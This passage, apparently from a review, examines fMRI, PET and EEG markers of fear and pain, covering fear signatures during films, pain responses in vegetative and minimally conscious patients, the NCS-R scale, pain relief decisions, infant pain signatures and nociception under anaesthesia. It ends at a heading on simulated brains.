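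Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists who hold a constructionist view of emotion would expect Wang and colleagues' result. They think "fear" is a category people learn, and that the brain constructs each instance to suit the situation, so the instances need not share a fixed neural pattern. Lebois and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea by having one group repeatedly imagine fear and anger in situations of physical harm, and another group in situations of harsh social judgment. Later scans suggested that the two groups had learned different forms of the same emotions.

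Constructionists can reconcile their view with the success of the VIFS by pointing out that a signature is a statistical summary. A map that predicts fear across many people need not match the activity in any one frightened brain, just as the average household may have 2.4 members although no household does. This is a good argument about the nature of fear, but it is less damaging to the use of a signature as a marker, which requires only enough overlap between instances to make useful predictions. The practical danger is that a signature trained on pictures of snakes and cliffs may miss the fear of a patient who dreads the next operation.

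### Fear during films

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing dynamic fear experiences in naturalistic contexts*, tested whether the existing signatures could follow fear as it rises and falls. They scanned 76 people during a short horror film and another 36 during an extract from *The Conjuring 2*. Separate groups of 30 rated their fear continuously while watching, and the researchers averaged these ratings to measure how frightening each moment was. Scores from the VIFS, the PINES, the common model and the fear classifier trained on animal pictures did not correlate significantly with the ratings of either film, and the highest correlation was 0.18.

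The researchers therefore trained a new signature, called CAFE, on clips lasting 30 to 50 seconds. They divided the brain into 463 areas and used the average activity in each area and the connectivity between every pair, which gave 106,953 connections. In 25 people left out of the training, its predictions correlated with fear ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a model that used only voxel activity. CAFE also tracked changes in fear during the longer films, so the older signatures' failure to do so can't be entirely due to using other people's ratings.

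Arousal still affected the CAFE score. In a further 63 people, CAFE distinguished frightening clips from disgusting, happy and neutral ones at least 86% of the time. But exciting happy clips and disgusting clips each scored higher than calm neutral ones about 76% of the time. A score above a calm baseline could therefore reflect pleasant excitement rather than fear.

Watching a film also differs from being in danger. *Neural signatures representing threats along the predatory imminence continuum*, by Qing, Yang and colleagues, uses interactions between predator and prey to study threats at different stages of approach. This should help researchers train markers on more than passive viewing.

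### A general marker as a sign of suffering

In principle, a marker of general negative feeling would be a better sign of suffering than a marker of pain or fear, because it could detect more forms of suffering. Of these signatures, the common model is closest to such a marker, since it responds to both pain and upsetting pictures. It also did fairly well in tests meant to rule out arousal. In 95 new people, its response to unpleasant pictures had an effect size of 0.86, while its response to pleasant pictures was close to zero (0.07). The two sets of pictures were about equally arousing in the original experiment.

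However, an average close to zero does not make the marker specific for individuals. If responses to both kinds of picture follow bell curves with similar spreads, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 65% each. The likelihood ratio would be 1.9, so a positive reading would raise a 10% chance of negative feeling to only 17%. Averaging more scans per person might improve accuracy.

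Pleasant photographs are also an easy test because few of them excite people as much as a fairground ride, sex or a close football match. Čeko and colleagues acknowledge that other rewarding experiences might activate similar patterns. Until researchers test the model on intense pleasure, nobody can tell whether a high score in a patient who can't speak reflects distress or excitement.

The question the volunteers answered also limits what the model can measure. Wanting to avoid an experience is closer to suffering than pain intensity is, and it would correctly separate a marathon runner who wants to race again from one who never wants to. It works less well for grief, because a widow may spend an evening crying over photographs of her husband and want to do the same the next day.

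## Pain responses in vegetative and minimally conscious patients

After a severe brain injury, some people come out of a coma into a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but show only reflexes and no visible awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show limited signs of awareness that come and go, such as following a relative with their eyes. Neither group can reliably tell a doctor whether something hurts, and many have pressure sores, stiffened joints or feeding tubes that would hurt most people.

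Vegetative patients can't be in pain by definition, because pain is an experience and the vegetative state is supposed to involve none. *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* (Markl, Yu et al., 2013) warns that this unproven assumption can lead to minor surgery without anaesthetic. But in a European survey described in *Disorders of Consciousness* (Pistoia, Sacco et al., 2016), 56% of doctors thought that vegetative patients could feel pain, and 96% thought that minimally conscious patients could.

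### Three PET studies

In the early studies, researchers gave patients electric shocks and used PET to see where blood flow in the brain increased. Laureys, Faymonville and colleagues (2002), in *Cortical processing of noxious somatosensory stimuli in the persistent vegetative state*, compared 15 vegetative patients with 15 healthy people, who found the shocks very unpleasant or painful. Although the patients' brains were using energy at only 40% of the normal rate, the shocks raised activity in the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex of every patient. The response seemed to stop there, as none of the 15 showed activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula or the anterior cingulate.

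Kassubek, Juengling and colleagues (2003), in *Activation of a residual cortical network during painful stimulation*, found a wider response in seven patients whose brains had gone without oxygen and who had been vegetative for 1.6 years on average. Painful shocks raised activity in both somatosensory cortices, the rear of the insula and the cingulate. One might expect a wider response from the patients in the 2002 study, who had been vegetative for only about a month. Statistical methods may explain part of the difference, because Kassubek and colleagues corrected only for the small volumes they searched, which makes weak responses easier to detect, and analysed the seven patients as a group. The patients' heart rate, breathing and blood pressure also rose markedly, but the body can react to harm without any feeling, as it can to threats.

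Boly, Faymonville and colleagues (2008), in *Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation*, used the 2002 set-up to scan five minimally conscious patients. The shocks activated the thalamus, the somatosensory cortices, the anterior cingulate and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. No region responded significantly less than in healthy volunteers, and the cortical part of the pain matrix responded more than it had in the vegetative patients. Weaker shocks can't explain this difference, because the vegetative patients' shocks were, if anything, stronger (14.2 milliamps on average, against 8.6).

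Boly and colleagues think the minimally conscious patients probably felt the shocks. Their comparison with healthy volunteers is limited evidence for this, since with five patients it could have detected only a large difference. The active area was only a third as big in the patients as in the volunteers (1,471 voxels, against 4,395). The researchers also counted activity in the patients only where the volunteers had responded, so the two maps were bound to look somewhat alike. The contrast with the vegetative patients is stronger evidence, but it is a difference between groups, and Boly and colleagues caution that this kind of PET can't reliably map a single patient's response.

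### Thirty patients, one at a time

Markl and colleagues scanned 30 vegetative patients using fMRI, which collects enough images to analyse each patient separately. Most of the patients had suffered a loss of oxygen to the brain. In each of three cycles, they received a shock to the left index finger every second for a minute, then rested for a minute. Fifteen healthy people received the same shocks and rated the pain at 3.9 out of 10 on average.

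Half of the patients responded in at least one region that Markl and colleagues classed as sensory. Nine (30%) responded in the anterior cingulate or the front of the insula, which they classed as affective, and eight of these nine also responded in a sensory region. Markl and colleagues conclude that at least some vegetative patients can experience pain.

The 50% figure depends on a broad definition of "sensory". Markl and colleagues counted the cerebellum as a sensory region, while acknowledging that it is not part of the pain matrix. In their patient-by-patient results, the cerebellum was the only sensory region that responded in eight of the 15 sensory responders. Excluding it would lower the figure to 7 of 30 patients, or 23%.

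The affective figure is also hard to interpret, because only nine of the 15 healthy volunteers (60%) showed an affective response, though all of them reported some pain. The two volunteers who gave the highest pain ratings, 6 and 7 out of 10, showed none. Markl and colleagues suspect that age was responsible, because the volunteers without a response were on average 18 years older than the others.

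Let p be the share of patients who felt pain, s the chance that someone in pain shows an affective response, and f the chance that someone who feels no pain shows one anyway. Then:

share of patients who respond = ps + (1 − p)f

The share of patients who responded was 0.30, while the share of volunteers who responded when in pain (s) was 0.60. If s is the same in patients, half of them were in pain if f, the response rate without pain, is zero, and none were if f is 0.30. The study provides no estimate of f because it compared the shocks only with rest. The value of s in patients is also uncertain, since damaged brains may respond less reliably than healthy ones.

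### Painful and painless stimuli

The PET studies had the same weakness. They had no painless stimulus for comparison, so a response to the shocks could have reflected their salience. Electric shocks also excite nerve fibres for touch. De Tommaso, Navarro and colleagues addressed this in *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli* (2015), using a version of the four-senses experiment that had challenged the pain matrix in healthy people. Nine patients and 11 healthy volunteers received painful laser pulses and painless electric pulses on the right hand, tones through earphones and a checkerboard pattern through goggles. The stimuli came in random order, 10 to 12 seconds apart.

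Scalp electrodes recorded a wave that follows any salient stimulus within half a second in healthy people. The table shows which stimuli produced this wave in each patient. The last column gives the patient's score for visible reactions to pain, from 0 to 9.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Laser | Touch | Sound | Light | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegetative | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
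| 2 | Vegetative | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Vegetative | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| 4 | Vegetative | Yes | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| 5 | Vegetative | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| 6 | Minimally conscious | Yes | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| 7 | Minimally conscious | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| 8 | Minimally conscious | Yes | No | Yes | No | 7 |
| 9 | Emerging from minimally conscious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

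The laser produced a wave in all nine patients, though it peaked late in the vegetative ones, at about 450 milliseconds instead of the usual 340. Some responses to the painless stimuli were missing. Deafness or blindness can't explain their absence, because every patient's cortex showed an earlier response to sound and light.

These results cast doubt on the conclusion that signals about injury barely get past the primary somatosensory cortex in vegetative patients. The wave that follows a laser pulse comes largely from the insula, the surrounding area and the anterior cingulate, which showed no response in the 2002 study. The new study included only five vegetative patients, but a brief electrical response may be easier to detect than a change in blood flow averaged over more than a minute of shocks.

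These results also make it harder to treat such activity as a sign of conscious pain. If minimally conscious patients feel the laser and vegetative patients don't, the wave's likelihood ratio would be 1, because it appeared in every patient of both kinds. Detecting it would then not help a doctor determine whether a patient felt pain. The alternative is that all five vegetative patients felt the laser, including patient 5, whose cortex had died across wide areas on both sides. The size of the wave also did not correlate with the patients' level of consciousness.

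de Tommaso and colleagues suggest that a badly damaged brain reserves its remaining capacity for stimuli that may be dangerous. The best evidence for this is the comparison with touch. In the volunteers, the painless electric pulse produced almost as large a wave as the laser (15 microvolts, against 15.5), but only two of the nine patients responded to it. So the patients' response to the laser was at least partly selective. But the researchers did not match the stimuli for salience. They also cite research in which the pain matrix of such patients responded to other people's cries of pain, which means that f in the equation above is probably not zero.

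Surprisingly, the painless stimuli were more informative about consciousness than the painful ones. Using only the responses to touch, sound and light, a statistical model correctly classified 90% of the 20 people as vegetative, minimally conscious or healthy. Most of those it classified correctly were healthy volunteers or vegetative patients. When the researchers tested the model on people it had not been fitted to, it correctly classified only one of the four minimally conscious patients.

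### Connections between regions

Communication between brain regions may matter more as evidence of suffering than isolated activity in the pain matrix. Laureys and colleagues found that the primary somatosensory cortex of vegetative patients was functionally disconnected from other parts of the cortex during the shocks. Boly and colleagues found that most of these connections still worked in the minimally conscious patients.

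"Functionally disconnected" is a statement about statistics, not about severed fibres. The method tests whether two regions' activity becomes more closely linked during the shocks. In its simplest form, the model is:

R = β₁T + β₂S + β₃(T × S) + ε

S is activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, R is activity in another region, and T is 1 during the shocks and 0 at rest. When S rises by one unit, R changes by β₂ at rest and by β₂ + β₃ during the shocks. A β₃ reliably different from zero means that the shocks changed the link between the two regions. In the healthy volunteers and the minimally conscious patients, the shocks changed the primary somatosensory cortex's link with the secondary somatosensory cortex or insula, and with parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes.

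The argument then relies on the theory, held by many neuroscientists, that people become aware of a stimulus only when the sensory cortex works together with the frontal and parietal lobes. Boly and colleagues go further and say that joint activity in these areas seems both necessary and sufficient for conscious perception. On this theory, the vegetative patients' brains responded to the shocks but the patients felt nothing, while the minimally conscious patients probably did feel them. The theory can also explain how a vegetative patient could have a response in the insula without feeling pain. Boly and colleagues note that the insula can also respond to painful heat in people under general anaesthesia.

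A correlation between activity in two regions doesn't show that either sends signals to the other, since both could be receiving signals from the thalamus. The findings of weak coupling and weak activity also aren't fully independent. If the frontal lobes hardly respond to the shocks, there is little activity there to correlate with activity in the somatosensory cortex.

Even if the theory is right, good connectivity is evidence that a patient is aware of something, but not necessarily of pain, since earlier research found a similar disconnection in vegetative patients listening to sounds. A doctor might therefore use connectivity to judge whether a patient is conscious, but would need other evidence that a conscious patient is in pain.

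The theory may also be wrong about pain. Wade and Hanrahan (2025) argue in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* that patients who groan or grimace at something that would normally hurt probably have an unpleasant experience. Networks that process harm evolved early and extend through the brainstem and midbrain, which often survive injuries that destroy much of the cortex. Wade and Hanrahan think the experience lasts only as long as the stimulus, and that the patient doesn't understand, dread or remember it.

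This resembles Panksepp's view of fear and has the same difficulty. Wade and Hanrahan describe grimacing and groaning as automatic behaviours that aren't evidence of consciousness, but later treat them as probable responses to an unpleasant state. They add that painkillers reduce these behaviours, but a drug would also do this if it weakened an unconscious reflex. Their argument does show that the connectivity argument assumes pain requires the cortex. Without that assumption, the midbrain activity that Laureys and colleagues found in all 15 vegetative patients could be evidence of pain.

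### Scoring visible reactions

Doctors rarely have a PET scanner to hand, and usually judge pain from behaviour. The scale in the table above is the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised (NCS-R), which researchers designed for these patients. An examiner presses on a fingernail for at least five seconds, or until the patient reacts, and then watches for ten seconds. The patient gets 0 to 3 points for each of three kinds of reaction:

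- **Movement:** none, abnormal posturing, pulling away, or reaching towards the place that hurts.
- **Voice:** none, groaning, other vocal sounds, or intelligible words.
- **Face:** none, reflex mouth movements or startle, grimacing, or crying.

The original Nociception Coma Scale also scored eye movements. Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain in patients with disorders of consciousness*, dropped these because they were no more common after noxious stimuli than after harmless ones. In 64 patients, a score of 4 or more on the revised scale detected nail pressure with 73% sensitivity and 97% specificity, a likelihood ratio of about 24.

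The ratio for the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised (NCS-R) is far better than the Neurologic Pain Signature's 3.1 in telling pain from heartbreak, but the comparison is unfair because the painless stimulus for the NCS-R was only a tap on the shoulder, and the researchers already knew when they had pressed the patient's nail. The scale detects a reaction to a harmful stimulus, which could be a reflex.

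Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues (2020), in *Nociception Coma Scale-Revised Allows to Identify Patients With Preserved Neural Basis*, used PET to try to link scores on the scale (NCS-R) more closely to experience. Among patients whose brain metabolism confirmed a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness, the highest score was 4, so the team set the threshold for possible pain at 5. Patients who reached it had better-preserved metabolism in the left insula. But this threshold assumes that patients with a confirmed diagnosis feel no pain, which is disputed. If Wade and Hanrahan are right, some of the patients who scored 3 or 4 were in pain.

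The choice of threshold greatly affects how many patients count as possibly in pain. Of de Tommaso and colleagues' nine patients, seven would count with a threshold of 4, but only four with a threshold of 5.

Brain measures and behaviour also conflict in individual patients. Patient 2 scored only 1 on the NCS-R, but the laser produced a larger wave in that patient's brain than in the average healthy volunteer. Markl and colleagues found that patients who pulled away from a painful stimulus tended to have fewer active brain regions than those who barely moved (a correlation of −0.60). However, *Can they Feel?* cites a study in which higher NCS-R scores went with more activity in the anterior cingulate. This only weakly supports the scale, because the cingulate responds to much besides pain.

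Some of the disagreement comes from the scale's reliance on movement. A patient who is paralysed or has a breathing tube can't score many of the points, however much something hurts. Fingernail pressure may also be the wrong test for someone whose main problem is a stiff shoulder. Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024) therefore compared fingernail pressure with stimuli chosen for each patient, such as moving a stiff limb, in *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*. The personalized stimuli produced higher scores, but they make patients harder to compare. *Clinimetric properties of the Nociception Coma Scale (-Revised)* reviewed eight studies and judged the scale valid and useful, but noted that one group of researchers had carried out nearly all of them.

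### Misdiagnosis and hidden awareness

A vegetative diagnosis means that doctors saw no signs of awareness, but they often miss such signs. Jain and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, cite three studies that re-examined patients with this diagnosis and found signs of awareness in 18 of 44, 17 of 44 and 16 of 40, or about 40% overall. Wade and Hanrahan think this figure is mistaken. In their view, a patient's responsiveness varies continuously and from hour to hour, so two examiners can reach different answers without either being wrong. For decisions about pain relief, either interpretation suggests that a vegetative diagnosis from a single examination is poor evidence that a patient feels nothing.

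Careful examination reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some patients who show no awareness at the bedside still produce the expected brain activity when researchers ask them to imagine playing tennis. Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, report that in some large studies nearly a quarter of clinically unresponsive patients had hidden awareness of this kind.

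Undetected awareness could account for some of the fMRI results. Markl and colleagues examined 26 of their 30 patients repeatedly with a standard scale, so the 40% misdiagnosis rate probably doesn't apply to them. But if a quarter of the 30 had hidden awareness, that would be seven or eight people, close to the nine who showed affective responses. We don't know whether they were the same people. Scanning each patient for both hidden awareness and a response to pain would be much more informative than scanning only for a response to pain, because a patient who can follow instructions may also be able to answer questions about pain.

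Contrada and colleagues recommend combining measures in this way. They treat the probability of pain as depending on both the patient's general capacity for consciousness and the response to a harmful stimulus. They note that newer measures aren't specific to pain either. Sweating and heart rate respond to many kinds of stress and arousal, and drugs, sedation and room light all affect pupil size. *Evaluation of pressure-induced pain in patients with disorders of consciousness* (2025) concerns near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood. This could make bedside testing easier, but the light reaches only the outer part of the cortex, so it would miss the anterior cingulate and most of the insula.

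Contrada and colleagues describe research that repeatedly paired a signal with a harmful stimulus in unresponsive patients. Some patients' skin and heart responses suggested that they had learned the connection, and these patients later became minimally conscious. The finding is at odds with Wade and Hanrahan's claim that unresponsive patients are unlikely to anticipate pain, although the body can learn to react to a warning without any feeling of dread.

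### Deciding whether to give pain relief

Doctors have to decide whether to give pain relief without knowing whether the patient is in pain. Suppose relief prevents harm B if the patient is in pain and causes harm C either way. Treatment is then worthwhile if pB > C, where p is the probability of pain. If untreated pain would be 20 times as bad as the side effects of a mild painkiller, any chance of pain above 5% justifies giving it.

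A brain scan would seldom change this decision. Markl and colleagues found no affective response in 40% of their healthy volunteers during pain. Even if that response never occurred without pain, its absence would lower a 50% probability of pain only to 29%, far above the 5% needed. Boly and colleagues concluded that their own results did not justify withholding pain relief from vegetative patients. They added that painkillers may prevent harmful surges of stress hormones, even in patients who feel nothing.

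Recent guidance follows similar reasoning. Contrada and colleagues advise doctors to assume pain is possible while they are uncertain, and to look first for a cause they can remove, such as a blocked catheter or an uncomfortable position. If the patient needs drugs, they suggest paracetamol or anti-inflammatories for pain from an injury, with opioids where necessary, and other drugs for nerve pain or muscle spasms. Doctors should raise doses gradually, because sedation can hide signs of returning awareness. Wade and Hanrahan advise keeping painful procedures to a minimum, even for patients who show no reaction, and giving painkillers beforehand where appropriate. *Pain in Persons with Disorders of Consciousness* (Zasler, Formisano and Aloisi, 2022) states that Italian law requires doctors to assess and treat patients' pain.

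Contrada and colleagues also recommend comparing a patient's reactions before and after a painkiller. Like the forced-choice test for the Neurologic Pain Signature, this compares patients with themselves. A lower score after an opioid is still ambiguous, because it could reflect drowsiness as well as pain relief. Paracetamol is less sedating, and scores on another scale, the Brain Injury Nociception Assessment Measure, fell after patients took it. After a randomised trial of pain relief during physiotherapy, *Evaluation of the effect of analgesic treatment* called for scales sensitive to the dose.

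Caution is harder to apply to decisions about keeping a patient alive. Wade and Hanrahan report that families and doctors often discuss pain when they consider withdrawing tube feeding, and that the possibility of pain has influenced judgments in the UK's Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack the capacity to make their own. Wrongly assuming that a patient is in pain does little harm when the decision is whether to give paracetamol, but it could count in favour of letting the patient die when the decision is whether to continue tube feeding.

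## Pain signatures in newborns and under anaesthesia

Newborns can't report pain, and scientists once concluded that their reactions to injury were only reflexes. In the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on infants using drugs that stopped them moving but without adequate pain relief (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015, *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*). Today doctors generally assume that newborns feel pain and that patients under general anaesthesia don't. Harmful stimuli activate the brain in both groups, and researchers have interpreted this activity by comparing it with brain activity in awake adults.

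### Comparing newborn and adult brains

Goksan and colleagues scanned ten healthy babies less than a week old and ten adults while pressing a pin-like probe against the left foot without breaking the skin. The babies received forces of 32, 64 and 128 millinewtons, and the adults also received 256 and 512. The strongest force for babies was about the weight of 13 grams.

The probe activated 20 brain regions in the adults, and 18 of them also responded in the babies, including the thalamus, the anterior cingulate and much of the insula. The babies showed no response in the amygdala, the front of the insula or the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Goksan and colleagues think the babies' experience was probably similar to the adults', though it may have lacked some of what makes pain aversive to an adult.

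They acknowledge that this is a reverse inference. It is also a rather loose one, because they counted a region as active if more than one voxel in it passed the statistical threshold, and treated large structures such as the visual cortex as single regions. The study did not include a harmless touch for comparison. Unlike the adults, the babies showed activity in the auditory cortex and hippocampus. They drifted between sleep and quiet wakefulness during the scan, so some of their brain activity may reflect being roused.

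The babies' brains responded more widely than the adults'. A force of 128 millinewtons activated 14% of the babies' voxels but less than 1% of the adults', and even 512 millinewtons activated only 9% of the adults'. Newborns may be more sensitive to pain, or their thinner skin may let a stronger signal through. Activity rose significantly with force in 11 regions of the adults' brains but in none of the babies', though the babies were tested with only three forces.

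### Fitting an adult map to a newborn brain

Applying a signature requires a match for every weighted voxel, which is much harder to find than a matching region. In 2015, Goksan and colleagues avoided comparing babies with adults voxel by voxel because they thought the differences in anatomy would make the results unreliable. Several of the same researchers attempted it five years later. Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, applied the NPS and SIIPS1, the signature designed to capture influences on pain that the NPS misses, to 37 newborns. The preprint, *Inferring the infant pain experience*, gives the steps they used to align the images:

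1. Line up the baby's fMRI images with a detailed anatomical scan of the same baby.
2. Stretch and bend the anatomical scan to fit an average brain of the same age.
3. Continue through a series of week-by-week averages to a 44-week brain, with age counted as in pregnancy.
4. Continue through average brains of older children to the standard adult brain.

If T(i) is the place in the baby's brain that ends up at adult voxel i, the score is:

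S = Σᵢ wᵢ x(T(i))

Here wᵢ is the adult weight at location i, and x(T(i)) is the baby's activity at the matching location. The alignment derives T from the shape of the brain, so it can't show whether the tissue at T(i) already does what the tissue at i does in an adult.

### Which signatures carried over

Duff and colleagues applied forces of 64 and 128 millinewtons to two groups of babies, each scanned on a different machine. They also analysed data from ten adults, probably the same ten as in 2015, since the ages and pain descriptions match exactly. The table shows the main results, with infant results for the 128-millinewton force.

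| | Adults | Infant group A | Infant group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| NPS | Present | Present (p = 0.048) | Present (p = 0.001) |
| Activity where the NPS has positive weights | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Activity where the NPS has negative weights | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| SIIPS1 | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Four control signatures | Absent | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers measured the match with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The babies averaged between 0.008 and 0.018, and the adults between 0.012 and 0.024 at the same forces. A cosine similarity of 0.02 means that the signature's pattern accounts for about 0.04% of the image, measured by squared voxel values. Noise in many thousands of voxels lowers the similarity, and the statistical test shows only whether the average is reliably above zero. It was, but such a weak match could hardly identify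 pain in a single baby.

Duff and colleagues state in their summary that the NPS reliably tracked stimulus strength in infants. The evidence for this is weak, and they later write that they had not confirmed it. The score was higher for the stronger force in both groups, but not significantly. When they used just the regions with positive weights, the increase was significant only with the two groups combined (p = 0.034).

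They suggest that SIIPS1 was absent because newborns don't yet have the expectations and sense of context that shape adult pain. There is a less interesting possibility. Suppose the probe raised activity by the same amount, c, everywhere in a baby's brain. The score would then be:

S = c(W₊ − W₋)

W₊ is the sum of the positive weights and W₋ is the total size of the negative ones. Regions with positive weights would seem to match the signature and regions with negative weights would seem to contradict it, as happened in the babies for both the NPS and SIIPS1. The total could be positive for one map and negative for another, depending only on whether W₊ or W₋ is larger in each map.

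Goksan and colleagues found no activity in regions such as the olfactory cortex, so the real response was not uniform across the brain. Duff and colleagues also removed signals from the white matter and the fluid around the brain, which would reduce the effect of a widespread rise, but such a rise could still explain part of the result. One of the four control signatures represents a change across the whole brain and would have tested this directly. The others represent seeing someone else in pain, social rejection and negative emotion. Duff and colleagues applied to the babies only the signatures that had responded in the adults, so they left out all four controls. They acknowledge that the specificity of the signatures in infants needs further investigation.

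### EEG responses and pain relief in infants

Duff and colleagues don't consider fMRI a practical way to measure infant pain on a ward. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, is cheaper and easier to use there. In 2017 Caroline Hartley and others at Oxford published an EEG template for infant pain, a fixed wave shape that researchers look for in a baby's recording. Mika reports in *New Method Can Sense Babies' Pain* that the study involved 72 infants and that the wave appeared less than a second after a painful event. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the response was somewhat smaller in babies who had a pain-relieving gel on their skin.

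A local anaesthetic acts on nerves in the skin, so this result suggests that the wave depends on signals from the injured spot. The wave would shrink in the same way even if the babies felt nothing, so the result supports the template only as a measure of nociception. The template is still useful for comparing painkillers that block injury signals.

Nurses often give babies sugar solution before a blood test, and it lowers the babies' scores on clinical pain scales. But *Improving the treatment of infant pain* describes a randomised trial in which sugar changed neither the brain's EEG response to a heel lance (a small cut to draw blood) nor the reflex that pulls the leg away. Sugar may calm babies who are still in pain, or it may relieve their pain in a way that the EEG response doesn't reflect, just as the NPS doesn't reflect most of the relief from placebos. Researchers could ask adults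 whether they were still in pain, but babies can't tell them.

Behaviour often doesn't match the brain response, so it can't settle the matter. In *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour*, Hartley, Goksan and colleagues (2015) found that the brain's response in 30 newborns grew with the force of a stimulus, even when the stimulus was too weak to change clinical pain scores. The brain response can also be missing when it is expected. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, a heel lance produced a clear wave in only 33 of 49 babies.

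### Brain responses under general anaesthesia

Anaesthetists usually combine a drug that causes unconsciousness, such as propofol, with an opioid that weakens injury signals, and often a third drug that paralyses the muscles. *Effects of propofol anesthesia on the processing of noxious stimuli* (Lichtner, Auksztulewicz and colleagues, 2018) tested propofol's effects using fMRI, electrical recordings and spinal reflexes. Low to medium doses abolished responses to harmless and moderately harmful stimuli. Intense stimuli still produced responses in the spinal cord and brain, even under anaesthesia deep enough to cause burst suppression, an EEG pattern in which the brain's electrical activity repeatedly almost stops.

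However, higher doses of propofol abolished the response in the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex and greatly increased it in the frontal cortex. The NPS has large positive weights in the insula, so its score might well fall as the anaesthesia deepened, even though the brain was still responding strongly.

A second 2018 study by Lichtner's group found that brain responses also persisted when volunteers received the opioid remifentanil. Pujol, Martínez-Vilavella and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of remifentanil on brain responses to noxious stimuli*, point out that this activity only marginally involved regions that process pain, and that the electric shocks also excited other kinds of nerve fibre. They instead pressed on the thumbnails of 26 sedated volunteers, using a pressure each had rated 6 or 7 out of 10 for pain while awake.

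With a low dose of remifentanil on top of the propofol, the pressure activated the primary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate. With a medium dose, it mainly activated the visual and auditory cortices, thalamus, brainstem and frontal lobe, which the researchers interpret as general arousal. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the low and medium doses, however, so the apparent shift from pain processing to arousal is uncertain. With a high dose, the pressure produced no significant activity, but Pujol and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that nociception had stopped, since fMRI can miss weak responses.

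In *EEG responses to standardised noxious stimulation during clinical anaesthesia*, the usual EEG wave after a painful shock disappeared once patients received propofol. The researchers doubt that this was pain relief, because propofol has no lasting effect on how much pain people report. But in *Noxious stimulation in children receiving general anaesthesia*, Hartley, Poorun and colleagues studied 51 children under the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane and found that harmful stimuli increased slow brain waves. Whether injury signals seem to reach an anaesthetised brain therefore depends partly on the drug and on which response researchers measure.

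*Integrating multidimensional nociceptive-related cortical features for unsupervised assessment of anesthesia states*, a rat study from May 2026, uses the cortex's responses to painful laser pulses to assess the state of anaesthesia. A response that varies with the depth of anaesthesia is harder to use as a marker of pain, because a change in it could mean either that the injury signal is weaker or that the animal is less conscious.

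### Is the absence of pain known or assumed?

*Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation* (March 2026) states as fact that unconsciousness prevents people from feeling pain even though injury signals still reach the brain. That is true by definition if "unconscious" means having no experiences. But an anaesthetist can observe only that a patient doesn't respond, not that the patient has no experiences.

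Patients usually lie still during surgery and remember nothing afterwards. This is not strong evidence that they felt no pain, because the drugs they are given can paralyse muscles and prevent memories from forming. Changes in heart rate and stress hormones are also weak evidence of pain, because they can occur without any feeling. NYSORA's *Rethinking nociception during anesthesia*, which summarises a 2026 review, lists both among the body's responses to surgery.

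The isolated forearm technique is more informative. Before giving a paralysing drug, researchers inflate a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out, so the person can still move that hand to answer questions. *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia* describes 25 volunteers who received propofol, remifentanil and a paralysing drug. Ten of them responded to questions after a noxious stimulus.

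The result shows that a person can appear anaesthetised and still understand a question. It doesn't mean that 40% of surgical patients are awake, because the researchers had deliberately reduced the propofol. They also raised or lowered the dose from one volunteer to the next, a method that usually aims for the level at which about half of people respond. A failure to respond is weaker evidence, since someone might feel pain but be too confused to answer.

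The case that people feel no pain under very deep anaesthesia is good but indirect, because nobody can ask them while they are unconscious. Propofol changes how brain regions communicate, and many researchers think that consciousness depends on such communication. Burst suppression is also far from any normal waking state, and it would be surprising if a person in that state felt the surgery.

### The same activity, two interpretations

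This uncertainty makes it hard to use anaesthetised patients to measure a marker's specificity. Suppose a marker is positive in 60 of 100 deeply anaesthetised people during surgery. If none of them feels pain, its specificity in this group is only 40%. If all of them do, the same scans give a sensitivity of 60% and can't be used to measure specificity.

One way to avoid the problem is to claim evidence of nociception rather than pain. *fNIRS brain measures of ongoing nociception during surgical incisions under anesthesia* describes near-infrared measurements of blood oxygen in the brain during operations. The researchers are confident that they measured nociception, because the signal coincided with the incision, came from regions that process injury signals and shrank when patients received an opioid, but they are careful about calling it pain. The infant EEG template has passed similar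 tests, so it supports a similar conclusion.

Goksan and colleagues took newborns' brain activity in regions such as the somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate as evidence of an experience like an adult's. Pujol and colleagues took activity in the same two regions, in volunteers on propofol, only as a sign that remifentanil had not fully suppressed nociception. Both interpretations may be right, because a newborn is more likely to be conscious than a volunteer on propofol, though that judgement rests on evidence other than the scans.

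In the adults Duff and colleagues studied, the NPS score correlated at 0.61 with how much the probe hurt. In the babies, they could compare the score only with the force of the probe. They propose testing the signatures in children aged six and over, who can rate their own pain. If the score tracked those ratings, the case for using it in infants would be stronger, but applying it to newborns would still mean extrapolating from children old enough to rate their pain.

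## Applying an fMRI pain classifier to a simulated brain

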